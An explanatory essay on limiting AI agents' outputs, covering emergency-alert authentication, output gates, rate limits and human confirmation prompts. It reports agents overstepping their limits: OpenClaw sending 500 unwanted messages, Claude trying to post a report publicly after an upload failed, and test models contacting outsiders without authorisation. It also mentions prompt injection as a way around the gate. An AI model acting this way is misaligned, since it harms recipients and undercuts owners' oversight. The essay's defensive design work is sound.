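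The FCC estimates that the three duties will cost at most $26 million a year, or about $1,000 for each of 25,800 broadcasters and other providers, assuming ten hours of work per provider. The FCC calls this estimate conservative, and it is probably high for a station that only has to change a few passwords. But a station that has to hire someone to install a firewall could pay more in the first year.

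The case for the benefits is weaker. The FCC calculates that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009% of the US economy, but its order doesn't estimate how much disruption false alerts cause or how much of it the rules would prevent. The better argument is that the known attacks exploited the weaknesses the rules address, and that these are cheap to fix.

The narrower rule leaves some gaps. The 2022 proposal included multifactor authentication where applicable, but the final rule accepts a strong password alone, which gives no protection once someone steals it. Phone alerts are exempt because nobody has reported a successful attack on them.

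### Signing alerts and recognising duplicates

Better passwords don't help a station recognise a false alert from someone else, so the FCC has proposed that stations reject any internet alert without a valid digital signature.

To sign an alert, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender holds. The station's device decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key, computes its own fingerprint of the message it received, and compares the two. If they match, the message came from the holder of the private key and nobody changed it on the way.

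IPAWS already signs every alert it distributes, and stations must reject an alert with an invalid signature, but they may still broadcast one with no signature. The FCC allowed this in 2018 because many state and local authorities couldn't yet sign their alerts, but more than 2,000 authorities now use IPAWS. Checking signatures could cause a station to reject a genuine alert, but that risk seems small, since only 23 of the 20,682 participants in the 2023 test reported a problem with the signature.

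The FCC's firm proposal covers only alerts that arrive over the internet, although the agency introduces this as a plan to authenticate all alerts. The daisy chain is much harder to secure because it carries data slowly, as sound. An advisory group calculated in 2018 that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to the time needed to process an alert, and every station in the chain might add its own delay. Stations would also need internet access to renew the certificates that contain the public keys, but the daisy chain exists for emergencies in which the internet fails. An intruder might still be able to attach different speech to correctly signed codes. The FCC has asked for advice on these problems but has not proposed a rule for the daisy chain.

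It also wants phones to recognise duplicate alerts. Mobile operators number alerts differently, so a phone that moves between their networks may show the same alert twice. One operator uses different numbers on its older and newer networks, which the FCC identified as a possible source of duplicates during the 2025 Los Angeles County wildfires. A universal number for each alert, perhaps derived from the one IPAWS assigns, would let any phone recognise a repeat. Washington State's emergency managers told the FCC that duplicates tire people and erode their trust.

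Broadcast devices check whether the coded details of two alerts match exactly, so a small difference, such as another way of writing the location, makes a repeated alert look new.

The deadline for replies to comments on these proposals was 29 September 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026). No decision was known by early December.

Numbered messages would help with AI agents too. Suppose the centre's assistant posts a class change, the connection drops before the chat confirms it, and the assistant posts again. If the gate gives each approved output a number and the chat service rejects numbers it has already accepted, members get only one notification. The gate has to keep the number attached to the task, because an agent may reword its message before retrying, and software that compares wording would treat it as new.

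### From the gate to the loudspeaker

An output gate protects people only if nothing can bypass it or replace the output afterwards. The owner can check this by tracing the signal path back from the loudspeaker.

When the centre's manager does this, she finds four things that can play sound through the hall speakers. The first is the assistant, which goes through the gate. The second is a wired microphone in the office, and the third is a socket by the stage where dance teachers plug in their phones. She did not expect the fourth, an internet radio stream that the installer had set up as background music. The amplifier starts it after ten minutes of silence.

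She leaves the microphone and the socket alone because a person has to be in the building to use them. She disconnects the stream because whoever controlled it could play anything to the hall, and silence there does no harm. A radio station can't go silent as easily, but it could switch to a recording that is stored at the transmitter and can't be replaced remotely.

Message services also have backup paths. Some send a text message when a chat message fails, or place a call when nobody reads the text. Each channel differs in whom it reaches and how much it interrupts them, so each needs its own grant. If the gate fails, the agent's outputs should stop until someone repairs it. An emergency route around the gate would have no checks, and the agent or an intruder might find a way to trigger it.

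### Keeping the agent out of the settings

The manager also discovers that the amplifier has a settings page. It still uses the factory password, and anyone on the centre's guest Wi-Fi can open it. Someone using the page can choose which input the amplifier plays and switch off the fire-alarm override, which lets the fire alarm silence the amplifier so that people can hear the alarm's own sounders.

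The FCC's three duties suit a hall for 60 people well. She sets a long password, installs the overdue update and moves the amplifier to a network that only the gate and the office computer can reach. The work takes her about an hour.

The gate's login to the amplifier can play a message but can't open the settings page, and the assistant has no login. An agent with access to the settings could do harm without sending any output. For example, it could choose an input that bypasses the gate, or disable the override while trying to fix a humming noise. A prompt injection could lead it to do the same.

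There is a reasonable case for letting agents look after equipment, since small stations often have nobody to do it and an agent could notice a missing update the day it came out. The agent only needs permission to read the software version and report it to a person, who then installs the update. An owner who also wants an agent to install updates should use a separate agent that has no permission to send outputs, and have a person test the equipment before it goes back into use.

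### Sounds an agent must never make

Some sounds have a reserved meaning. People who hear the EAS tones expect an official warning, and people who hear a fire alarm leave the building. If an agent plays such a sound by mistake, it could cause a panic. If this happened often, people might start to ignore real alerts.

The equipment should make it impossible for the agent to produce these sounds, because the model can misread or lose an instruction never to play them. The centre's gate accepts only text for the hall speakers, which ordinary speech software reads aloud, so the assistant has no way to play a tone. It could still write "Leave the building now", so the gate also limits its messages to a template with a class, a time and a room.

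An agent that runs a radio station, like the four that Andon Labs put on air, can't work this way because it has to play music. A song or an advertisement might contain the alert tones without the agent noticing. The station can block them by putting a detector between the agent's audio and the alert device. If the detector came after the alert device, it would also block real alerts. It should be fairly reliable for the official tones, which follow a fixed standard, but less reliable for imitations.

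The centre's fire alarm needs stricter separation. The override signal runs from the alarm panel to the amplifier over its own wire, and no signal can travel back. The assistant can't start the alarm, silence it or put it into test mode, and the override still works if the network is down. The manager has the alarm company replace the option to disable the override on the settings page with a key switch in a locked cabinet.

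### A valid signature on a wrong message

The gate could sign the assistant's outputs, as IPAWS signs alerts, and a small device in front of the amplifier would play only messages with the gate's signature. An intruder who reached the network then couldn't make the loudspeakers play their own messages. This could be worth the expense at an airport with hundreds of loudspeakers and several suppliers, but it would add little for one amplifier on a separate network.

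A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but the sender can still be wrong. In 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert through the official system. A genuine message can also reach the wrong people. Langan (2026) reported in *Station Logs Catch Alaska EAS Test* that an October 2026 EAS test meant only for Alaska reached stations elsewhere in the country. Checking the sender would not have prevented this, because the test was genuine.

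This gap matters more with AI agents. An agent can misread a request, write a false announcement and send it through the proper channel, and the gate will sign it if it fits a grant. If the gate had signed the announcement about the yoga class, the signature would have proved that the deputy had approved those words, but not that the room upstairs was free.

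## Rate limits on calls, messages and announcements

An output gate that checks each announcement separately could approve the same correct announcement fifty times in a row. To prevent this, the gate also needs a rate limit, which caps how many outputs an agent may send in a given period.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had no such protection. In late January 2026, he set up OpenClaw, the program behind the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, to send him a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

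The cause of the flood of messages is unclear. Boyd called the software dangerous and patched its code himself. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reports that the software's creator, Peter Steinberger, said it was unfinished and that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines. A rate limit would have helped either way, because it works even when no one knows why an agent keeps sending messages.

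### How a token bucket works

Many rate limits use a method called a token bucket. Suppose the bucket holds up to ten tokens and starts full. When the agent tries to send a message, the gate removes one token and lets the message through, or refuses the message if the bucket is empty. The gate adds one token every six minutes unless the bucket is full.

If a faulty agent tries to send a message every second from six o'clock, the first ten leave within ten seconds and empty the bucket. The eleventh waits for the token that arrives at 6:06, the twelfth leaves at 6:12, and so on. At most about 20 messages leave in the first hour, and ten an hour after that. Sending 500 would take 49 hours, and Boyd would probably have switched the agent off long before then.

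The capacity and the refill rate can be set separately. A large bucket suits an agent that messages eight people at once to arrange a meeting and then sends nothing for a day. A slow refill limits the weekly total. In any period, the agent can send at most the capacity plus the tokens restored in that time.

A simpler limit counts messages and resets to zero at fixed times. If it allows 20 an hour and resets on the hour, an agent can send 20 messages just before seven and 20 more just after. A rolling limit prevents this by counting all messages sent in the last 60 minutes.

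The owner also has to decide what happens to a message when the bucket is empty. The gate could queue it, but each queued message needs an expiry time, because a reminder sent after the class has finished only confuses people. The gate should also give the agent a time when it may try again. It should take a token for every attempt, including those that seem to fail, because otherwise an agent that never gets a confirmation could resend a delivered message for hours.

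### What to count

Boyd's agent flooded two people with messages and also wrote to others who had no reason to expect one. A rate limit based on a single count would not have worked equally well against both problems.

| Limit on | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each recipient | A flood of messages to one person | One message each to 500 people |
| New contacts | Messages to people the owner has never written to | A flood of messages to the owner's family |
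| Each agent | One faulty agent | Many agents that each send a little |
| Each owner | A fleet of agents working for one owner | Many owners' agents writing to the same person |
| Each channel | A run of announcements in one hall | An agent that switches to another channel |

An output should therefore need a token from every bucket that applies to it. The limit on new contacts can be very low, perhaps three a day for a personal agent, because most people rarely write to more than a few strangers in a day. The limit on replies can be higher, since the other person has just written.

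Some US phone rules limit messages per event. eCFR's *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, which gives the federal rules as of July 2026, lets a delivery company send one notice per parcel to a mobile phone without prior consent, and up to two more if nobody was there to sign. Banks could send three fraud alerts per event over three days. Limits of this kind suit agents well. If a class moves to another time, members need one notice and perhaps one correction, even if the agent's rate limit allows more.

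FCC rules allow a caller to place up to three calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice to a home line in any 30-day period without the resident's consent, if the calls contain no advertising. Healthcare providers may call once a day, up to three times a week. The FCC reasoned that three calls give a non-commercial caller several chances to get a message across. It has since changed the rules on opt-outs and bank fraud alerts, effective 25 November 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. Calls to mobile phones mostly fall under stricter consent rules.

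### Why limits per agent fail for fleets

A company that runs 1,000 agents could limit each one to 20 messages an hour. Together, the agents could still send 20,000 messages an hour without any of them exceeding its limit, and the company could raise that total by starting more agents.

Each agent has to draw on a bucket shared by all of the owner's agents as well as its own. The shared bucket's count has to be kept in one place, because if ten copies of the gate each keep a separate count, the fleet can send ten times as much as the owner intended.

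WhatsApp made a similar change for businesses in October 2025, according to Techeconomy. It now applies one cap to a whole business account, so a company can no longer get around the limit by using several phone numbers. A company could still get around it by opening a second account under another name, if WhatsApp doesn't know that the same company owns both.

*§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a rule from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), normally lets a debt collector call someone about a debt up to seven times in seven days. After a conversation about that debt, the collector has to wait a week before calling again. These limits apply to each debt separately, so a person with several debts can get more than seven calls a week. The limits are also presumptions, so a collector can try to justify an eighth call, and seven calls can still count as harassment if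 they all come on one day.

The limit's weakness is that it applies to each debt separately. For *Evaluating Regulation F*, Ron-El and Kuehnhoff (2022) surveyed 117 consumer advocates, most of them lawyers, in June 2022, six months after the rule took effect. Of the 59 who answered the question about call limits, 39 said collectors generally complied. But an adviser in South Dakota said her clients normally had five to ten accounts, so the limit didn't really help them. If collectors used the full allowance for every account, such a client could lawfully get 35 to 70 calls a week. Ron-El and Kuehnhoff recommend a limit of three calls a week per person, regardless of the number of debts.

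The 39 favourable answers are weak evidence of compliance, because many clients ignore unknown numbers and can't say who called. But they suggest that a limit can work as written and still leave people with far too many calls.

Totals are hardest to calculate for a recipient who hears from many owners' agents. Suppose 200 people each ask their agent to phone the same restaurant for a table on Valentine's Day. No agent or owner has done anything excessive, but the restaurant can't use its phone all afternoon. Only the restaurant or its phone company can see the total. A simple cap on agent calls would be risky, because a prankster's agents could use up the allowance before real customers got through. The restaurant could instead send agents to a booking page and keep the phone for people who need it.

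### A budget for reach and interruption

Even if every message is counted accurately, a rate limit based on that count gives a call to one person the same weight as an announcement to thousands. An AI agent at an airport that is limited to two messages an hour could still interrupt everyone in the terminal twice an hour.

A budget can take account of this by giving each output a cost:

cost = number of people reached × weight for interruption

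Channels that force people to stop what they are doing have a higher weight. The weights below are illustrative, and no study has measured them. They start from a weight of 1 for one chat notification. The example assumes a class of 25 dancers for the phone calls.

| Output at the community centre | Reach | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phone call | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Calls to every dancer in the class | 25 | 10 | 250 |
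| Post on the public page | 5,000 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Announcement in the hall | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Post in the members' chat | 400 | 1 | 400 |

Suppose the assistant has a budget of 1,000 units a day. Two posts in the chat and one on the page would use 900 units. An announcement in the hall would bring the total to 1,200, so the gate would hold it. The existing grants would have allowed all four outputs, because each is within its own channel's limit.

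The result depends heavily on the weights. If an announcement had a weight of 10, it would use 600 units, more than a chat post instead of less. An owner can set the weights less arbitrarily by asking a few people in the hall how many chat notifications they would accept to avoid one interruption. Their answers will vary, and will change during an exam, so the budget is better for identifying a busy day than for choosing between two similar outputs.

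The budget also counts 400 chat messages to one person the same as one message to 400 people, though the first is harassment and the second is a notice. The owner still needs a separate limit for each recipient. A single false alarm can do great harm while using little of the budget, so a budget can't replace a check on what the message says.

A shared budget prevents an agent from switching to another channel when it reaches the limit on one. The CFPB recognises this problem in its official comments on debt collection. In its example, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week, which the call limit allows, and also sends several emails. The CFPB considers it likely that the calls and emails together amount to harassment.

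Collectors seem to have sent more written messages after the call limit took effect. Of the 48 advocates who answered Ron-El and Kuehnhoff, 27 had seen more text messages and 21 had seen more emails. But the same regulation confirmed that collectors could use texts and email, and the pandemic had also changed their habits, so the survey can't show that the call limit caused the increase.

### What WhatsApp's and arXiv's limits achieved

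WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it tries to slow the spread of rumours by limiting forwarding. A user can forward a message to at most five groups, or to only one if it has already been forwarded many times.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the limit of five. They collected images from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, rebuilt the network of groups and let a message spread through it like an infection. The limit delayed the message considerably, but it didn't stop content that people were very keen to share.

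A message can still reach many people when everyone obeys a limit of five groups per forward. If one person in each group forwards it to five new groups, it reaches 5 groups in the first round, 25 in the second and 125 in the third. With about 100 members in each group and no overlap, those 155 groups contain more than 15,000 people.

The stricter limit of one group should slow later rounds of forwarding, but heavily forwarded messages still circulated with both limits in place. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) examines more than five million messages from nearly 6,000 groups, donated by about 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and dated between October 2023 and June 2024. Only 74,037 of the messages, about 1.4%, had been forwarded at least five times, but they appeared in 2,364 groups. Among the most-forwarded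 messages, those with misinformation, hate speech or propaganda spread further than the harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues have no data from before the limits, so they can't say how much worse things would have been without them. A delay is still useful. In the 2019 data, 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group disappeared within two days, so if a rumour spreads more slowly, people may stop sharing it before it reaches everyone. With an agent, a delay also gives the owner time to notice a problem.

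Forwarding limits also affect an agent's reach. The centre's chat has 400 members, and each can forward a post to five other groups. The gate can only count the people an output reaches directly toward the limit, and a startling message will probably reach more people through forwarding than a dull one.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited submissions because of AI. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, each submitter has been allowed two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count too. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

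Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions might have grown even faster without it, and one month is a short test. But a cap on each submitter doesn't limit the total if more people submit. The cap also applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. An agent's owner could likewise rotate between several accounts.

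Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that arXiv is limiting the pace of science to what its volunteer moderators have time to handle, when researchers with AI tools can now do good work much faster. This is a serious objection to a limit on papers, since a reader can ignore a paper and a good one may be useful for years. It is less convincing for calls and announcements, because they use up recipients' attention, which doesn't increase when agents get faster.

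### Stops that need no one watching

A rate limit slows a faulty agent but does not stop it. The bucket described earlier would still let through 240 unwanted messages a day, so the gate should also monitor for signs of trouble and suspend the agent when it detects any.

Complaints are the clearest sign that an agent should stop sending messages. WhatsApp gives each business phone number a quality rating. According to an older version of WhatsApp's documentation, a business whose rating has been low for seven days can contact fewer customers a day. Seven days is far too long for an agent that can send hundreds of messages in an afternoon. For a small organisation, two complaints within an hour could be enough to pause the agent until a member of staff has looked at the messages. Someone could complain out of spite, but the pause would last only until that check was done.

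The limit can also go up in the same system. 360dialog's *Capacity, Quality Rating, and Messaging Limits* explains that a business that uses enough of its allowance may contact more customers the next day. An owner can similarly start a new agent on a low limit, though a few weeks without complaints are a better reason to raise it than heavy use.

A rate limit can depend on whether recipients reply, though silence is a weaker sign that they don't want the messages. In October 2025 WhatsApp began testing a monthly cap on messages to people who don't reply. Each message counts towards the cap unless the recipient answers, and WhatsApp hasn't disclosed how high the cap is, according to heise online's *WhatsApp fights spam*. Dario Betti, who heads the industry body Mobile Ecosystem Forum, writes that WhatsApp warns senders as they approach the cap and temporarily blocks further messages to people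 who haven't replied once they reach it. No figures on the test's effect are known.

The gate could block an agent from messaging a person again after two unanswered messages. This rule doesn't suit notices, such as a change of class time, because people don't usually reply to them. It also fails if the recipient has an agent too, because the two agents can keep answering each other indefinitely. Each conversation therefore also needs a maximum length.

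The third sign is repetition. An agent may reword a repeated message, so the gate should count outputs for each task or event. The time between outputs is also a useful sign. The CFPB's comments mention two unanswered calls to the same number within five minutes as a possible sign of harassment, even if the weekly total is within the limit.

A stop should cover all of the agent's channels, because a fault that floods the chat with messages may then flood the phone line with calls. Only a person should be able to lift the stop, after finding out what happened, because a stop that the agent could lift itself after an hour would only be another rate limit.

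### Who may lift a limit

Any limit will eventually block a message that people need. A burst pipe might require five updates in an hour, but the bucket may be empty because the assistant used its tokens on timetable changes that morning. The gate can reduce this risk by reserving the last two tokens for urgent messages.

The agent shouldn't decide what is urgent, because it may be wrong, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make a message seem urgent. As with new grants, the agent can ask for an exemption, but only an authorised person can approve one. The limit applies only to the agent, so that person can also send the message themselves, which is often quicker in a small organisation.

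US law handles urgent calls in two ways. The rules on prerecorded calls exempt calls made for emergency purposes from both the consent requirement and the three-call limit. This is simple, but it depends on how callers use the word "emergency". The debt-collection rule instead lets a collector justify an extra call afterwards. In one official example, a customer's payment has failed, and the collector calls to warn that the creditor will charge a late fee the next day. The collector has to show that time was short and that the harm was outside its control.

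For an agent, the two approaches work best together. A person lifts the limit immediately and gives a reason, and someone else reads the reason later. The exemption should specify the event, the channel and the number of extra messages, and it should expire the same day. The bank rule had this kind of ceiling, allowing even a fraud alert to go out only three times. The other checks stay in force, because an urgent message can still contain an error, such as a wrong room number.

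Staff start to use exemptions routinely when that is easier than fixing the ordinary limit. The owner can detect this by counting exemptions. If staff use one every week, either the limit is too low or they are calling routine messages urgent. The owner should raise the limit openly, with the usual checks, if it is too low, and refuse the next exemption request if the messages are routine.

### The centre's limits

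The community centre's manager already has daily limits in her grants. Before changing them, she looks through last term's messages and finds that the busiest day needed only two chat posts. She keeps the numbers but applies them to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day, so the assistant can't post twice in the evening and twice more the next morning.

She also adds a grant for replies in the chat. A reply under a member's question notifies only that member, so it doesn't need to count as a post to all 400.

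| Output | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Post in the members' chat | Two in any 24 hours | The gate holds the post |
| Reply to a member in the chat | A bucket of five, with one token back every 12 minutes, and no more than three replies a day to one member | The question goes to the office |
| Announcement in the hall | Two in any 24 hours, at least 30 minutes apart | The gate holds the announcement |
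| Post on the public page | One in any 24 hours | The gate holds the post |
| Incoming calls | One caller at a time | The next caller can leave a message |
| Outgoing calls | None | The gate blocks the call |
| Posts and announcements together | 1,000 units in any 24 hours | The gate holds the output |

The reply bucket allows at most ten replies in the first hour. Two complaints within an hour, or a third output about the same class change, suspend everything except incoming calls, because those callers chose to ring. Only the manager or her deputy can restart the assistant. Either can also lift a limit for one named event until the end of the day, and the other reads their reason that week.

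In January, snow closes the centre. At ten past eight the manager tells the assistant to cancel the day's six classes, and the assistant writes a separate post for each. The gate lets the first two through, about yoga and judo, and holds the other four. For several minutes, members reading the chat could think the remaining classes are going ahead, and one asks whether to set out for the pottery class.

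The manager lifts the limit for one extra post and has the assistant list all six cancellations in it. That brings the day's total to 1,200 units, which the exemption also covers. When the deputy reads the reason for the exemption that Friday, he suggests raising the limit to six posts a day. The manager prefers to change the template so that one post can list several classes. She also has the gate pass or hold all the posts from one request together.

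## Asking a person to confirm an output

On the snow day, the gate held four of the assistant's posts until the manager decided what to do with them. She decides by answering a confirmation prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one particular action before it goes ahead. The prompt protects the members only if she reads it and is prepared to refuse, and recent studies suggest that people approve many actions they never asked for.

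### Three ways to involve a person

If an agent asks its owner to approve every action, nothing happens without the owner's agreement, but a task with 200 steps produces 200 prompts.

Alternatively, a second AI model can review each action, allow those it considers safe, and block the others or refer them to a person. Coding agents, which write and run software, moved towards this arrangement in 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent can replace the user's approval when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs permission to act outside the protected area where it works. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a similar reviewer became the default in August for many subscribers to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

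The owner can also set standing rules, as the centre's manager did in her grants. Choosing "allow" or "never" makes the decision in advance, while choosing "ask" leaves it until a prompt appears.

### An experiment with 113 people

In August 2026 Yan compared the three arrangements in a user study separate from the tool-labelling test. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it handled email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

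The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as replying to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task: calling the airport to confirm the flight, posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages.

One group decided on every action. Another decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had escalated. The third group set one rule each for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, and was then prompted only when a rule required it.

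| | Approving everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the airport call when asked | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Approved the public travel post when asked | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |

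After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The required actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups.

Standing rules did badly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules on sending and publishing, and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 in a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

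Fatigue probably doesn't explain these approvals. People in the group saw about 11 prompts each and spent an average of nine seconds on each one, long enough to read a short sentence. Some participants seem to have approved specific actions that they had earlier rejected in general. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" to a question about a similar situation before the simulated day and later got a prompt about a matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. The study can't show why they changed their minds.

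The reviewing model missed no overreach either. It escalated all seven actions, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. It also handled the five outputs to other people correctly, passing the three that the tasks required and escalating the airport call and the public post. Here the person answering the prompt was less reliable than the model, although five outputs are too few to prove a reviewer reliable.

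The study has a single author, and approving a purchase in a simulation costs nothing. Yan first assigned people at random, but later added participants only to the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the gaps were similar, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. The rules were also very broad. One rule covered both the reply to the dinner host and the public post. Narrower grants like the centre's might do better, but Yan did not test any.

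The definition of overreach is strict, since it includes the airport call, which most participants evidently wanted. Excluding that call, people approved 32% of the overreach they were shown when they decided on everything, 40% with model review and 61% under their own rules, so the three conditions stay in the same order.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an owner may be happy with a weak permission system.

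### How attention wears off

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. People who get many more tend to approve without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. This is easiest to see with coding agents, which can prompt users dozens of times a day. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands.

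Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers may have been more careless than usual because they had no projects of their own to lose. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. But even the early figure of 17% is far below the 59.6% of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when they decided on everything. Yan's prompts were plain sentences, and more than a third of them concerned overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many good ones. The two tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the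 results suggest that prompts work better when they are easy to read and mainly concern doubtful cases.

Developers' own accounts are more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always notice their own habits or admit to them.

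About 77% of respondents also said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. The centre's manager has the same problem at five to six, when people are arriving for class and the phone is ringing.

No comparable approval rate is known for OpenAI's users. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer, a model that approves around 99% of the actions it checks. OpenAI also states in its documentation that the reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and checks an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. An agent that already has an open channel inside the boundary could therefore send a message without a review.

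### Sending people fewer decisions

These results support combining fixed grants, a reviewing model and a person, as long as few decisions reach the person. Under the centre's existing limits, the manager should rarely see more than three or four prompts a day.

At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewing model blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A rule that checked only whether Claude was allowed to upload the report might have allowed the attempt.

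Approving a plan also reduces the number of prompts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review and edit the whole plan before the agent starts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to treat approving a plan as a real decision, although they may also find more to dislike in a plan. A plan for outputs can settle which people to contact and through which channels, but approving it can't replace approving the messages, because the agent usually hasn't written them yet.

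Another way is to let the agent work without interruption and then review its results all at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the usual arrangement and had the same success rate. The same method suits outputs, because nobody receives a draft until it is approved. The centre's assistant could prepare a week's notices on Monday for the manager to read in one sitting. She should still approve each one separately, because one bad message is easy to overlook among twelve.

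### Agents that forget to ask

Even a well-designed confirmation prompt is useless if the agent doesn't show it. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to pause for the user's approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in testing, ChatGPT agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. OpenAI considers the first figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

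OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models communicated with outsiders without authorisation in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the confirmation policy, the rate fell from 12.9% to 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.7% to 1.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Changing the model reduced the rate much more than adding the policy did. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

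Long assignments make it harder for an agent to remember what it may do. OpenAI gave its always-on agents, the dots, a series of related tasks with changing limits. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, and the moderate ones had limited consequences, such as an edit to a shared document. But the result is a good reason to end approvals with each task, so the agent can't carry them over to the next one.

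Whatever the agent forgets, the gate still holds every output with an "ask" rule.

### What a good prompt shows

People also approve harmful actions because they can't tell what the prompt means. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents that misused files. In 105 of them, user review contributed to the misuse. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the prompt gave them too little information in 31, with some overlap. Public reports favour spectacular failures, so these numbers don't measure how often such failures happen.

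In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, changed the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command. A short prompt can be just as obscure, because a user who lets an agent run a setup script approves whatever the script contains.

For an output, the equivalent would be "Send update to members?" The prompt should instead contain six things.

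| Part | What the person should see | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Every word, or the finished recording | The agent's summary |
| Recipients | The people or group, and how many | "Members" |
| Channel | Where the output will appear and under whose name | The name of a tool |
| Time | The exact time of sending | "Later today" |
| Withdrawal | Whether the sender can take it back, and how completely | A delete button with no explanation |
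| Task | The original request, and anything the agent has added | The agent's reason for sending |

The gate has to fill in these parts from the tool call, the platform and the record of the request, rather than from the agent's own description.

A confirmation prompt that shows the original request lets the person check whether the agent has gone beyond it. Yan's prompts showed the action and the data, recipient or amount, but not whether the action was part of the task. No study has yet tested whether adding that information would make people refuse more often. A reviewing model can list what the agent has added to the request, but it may miss something, so the prompt should quote the request in full.

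Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and adding a stronger warning if it can't. Outputs can rarely be fully undone, so that warning would appear nearly every time and soon lose its effect. The gate should show it only for channels where an output can't be withdrawn at all, such as calls and loudspeakers.

The prompt should also leave out a "don't ask again" option. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a narrow "allow" rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure instead of a real preference. An owner can act on both points by reviewing the proposed rules once a month, with a list of the messages each rule would have let through.

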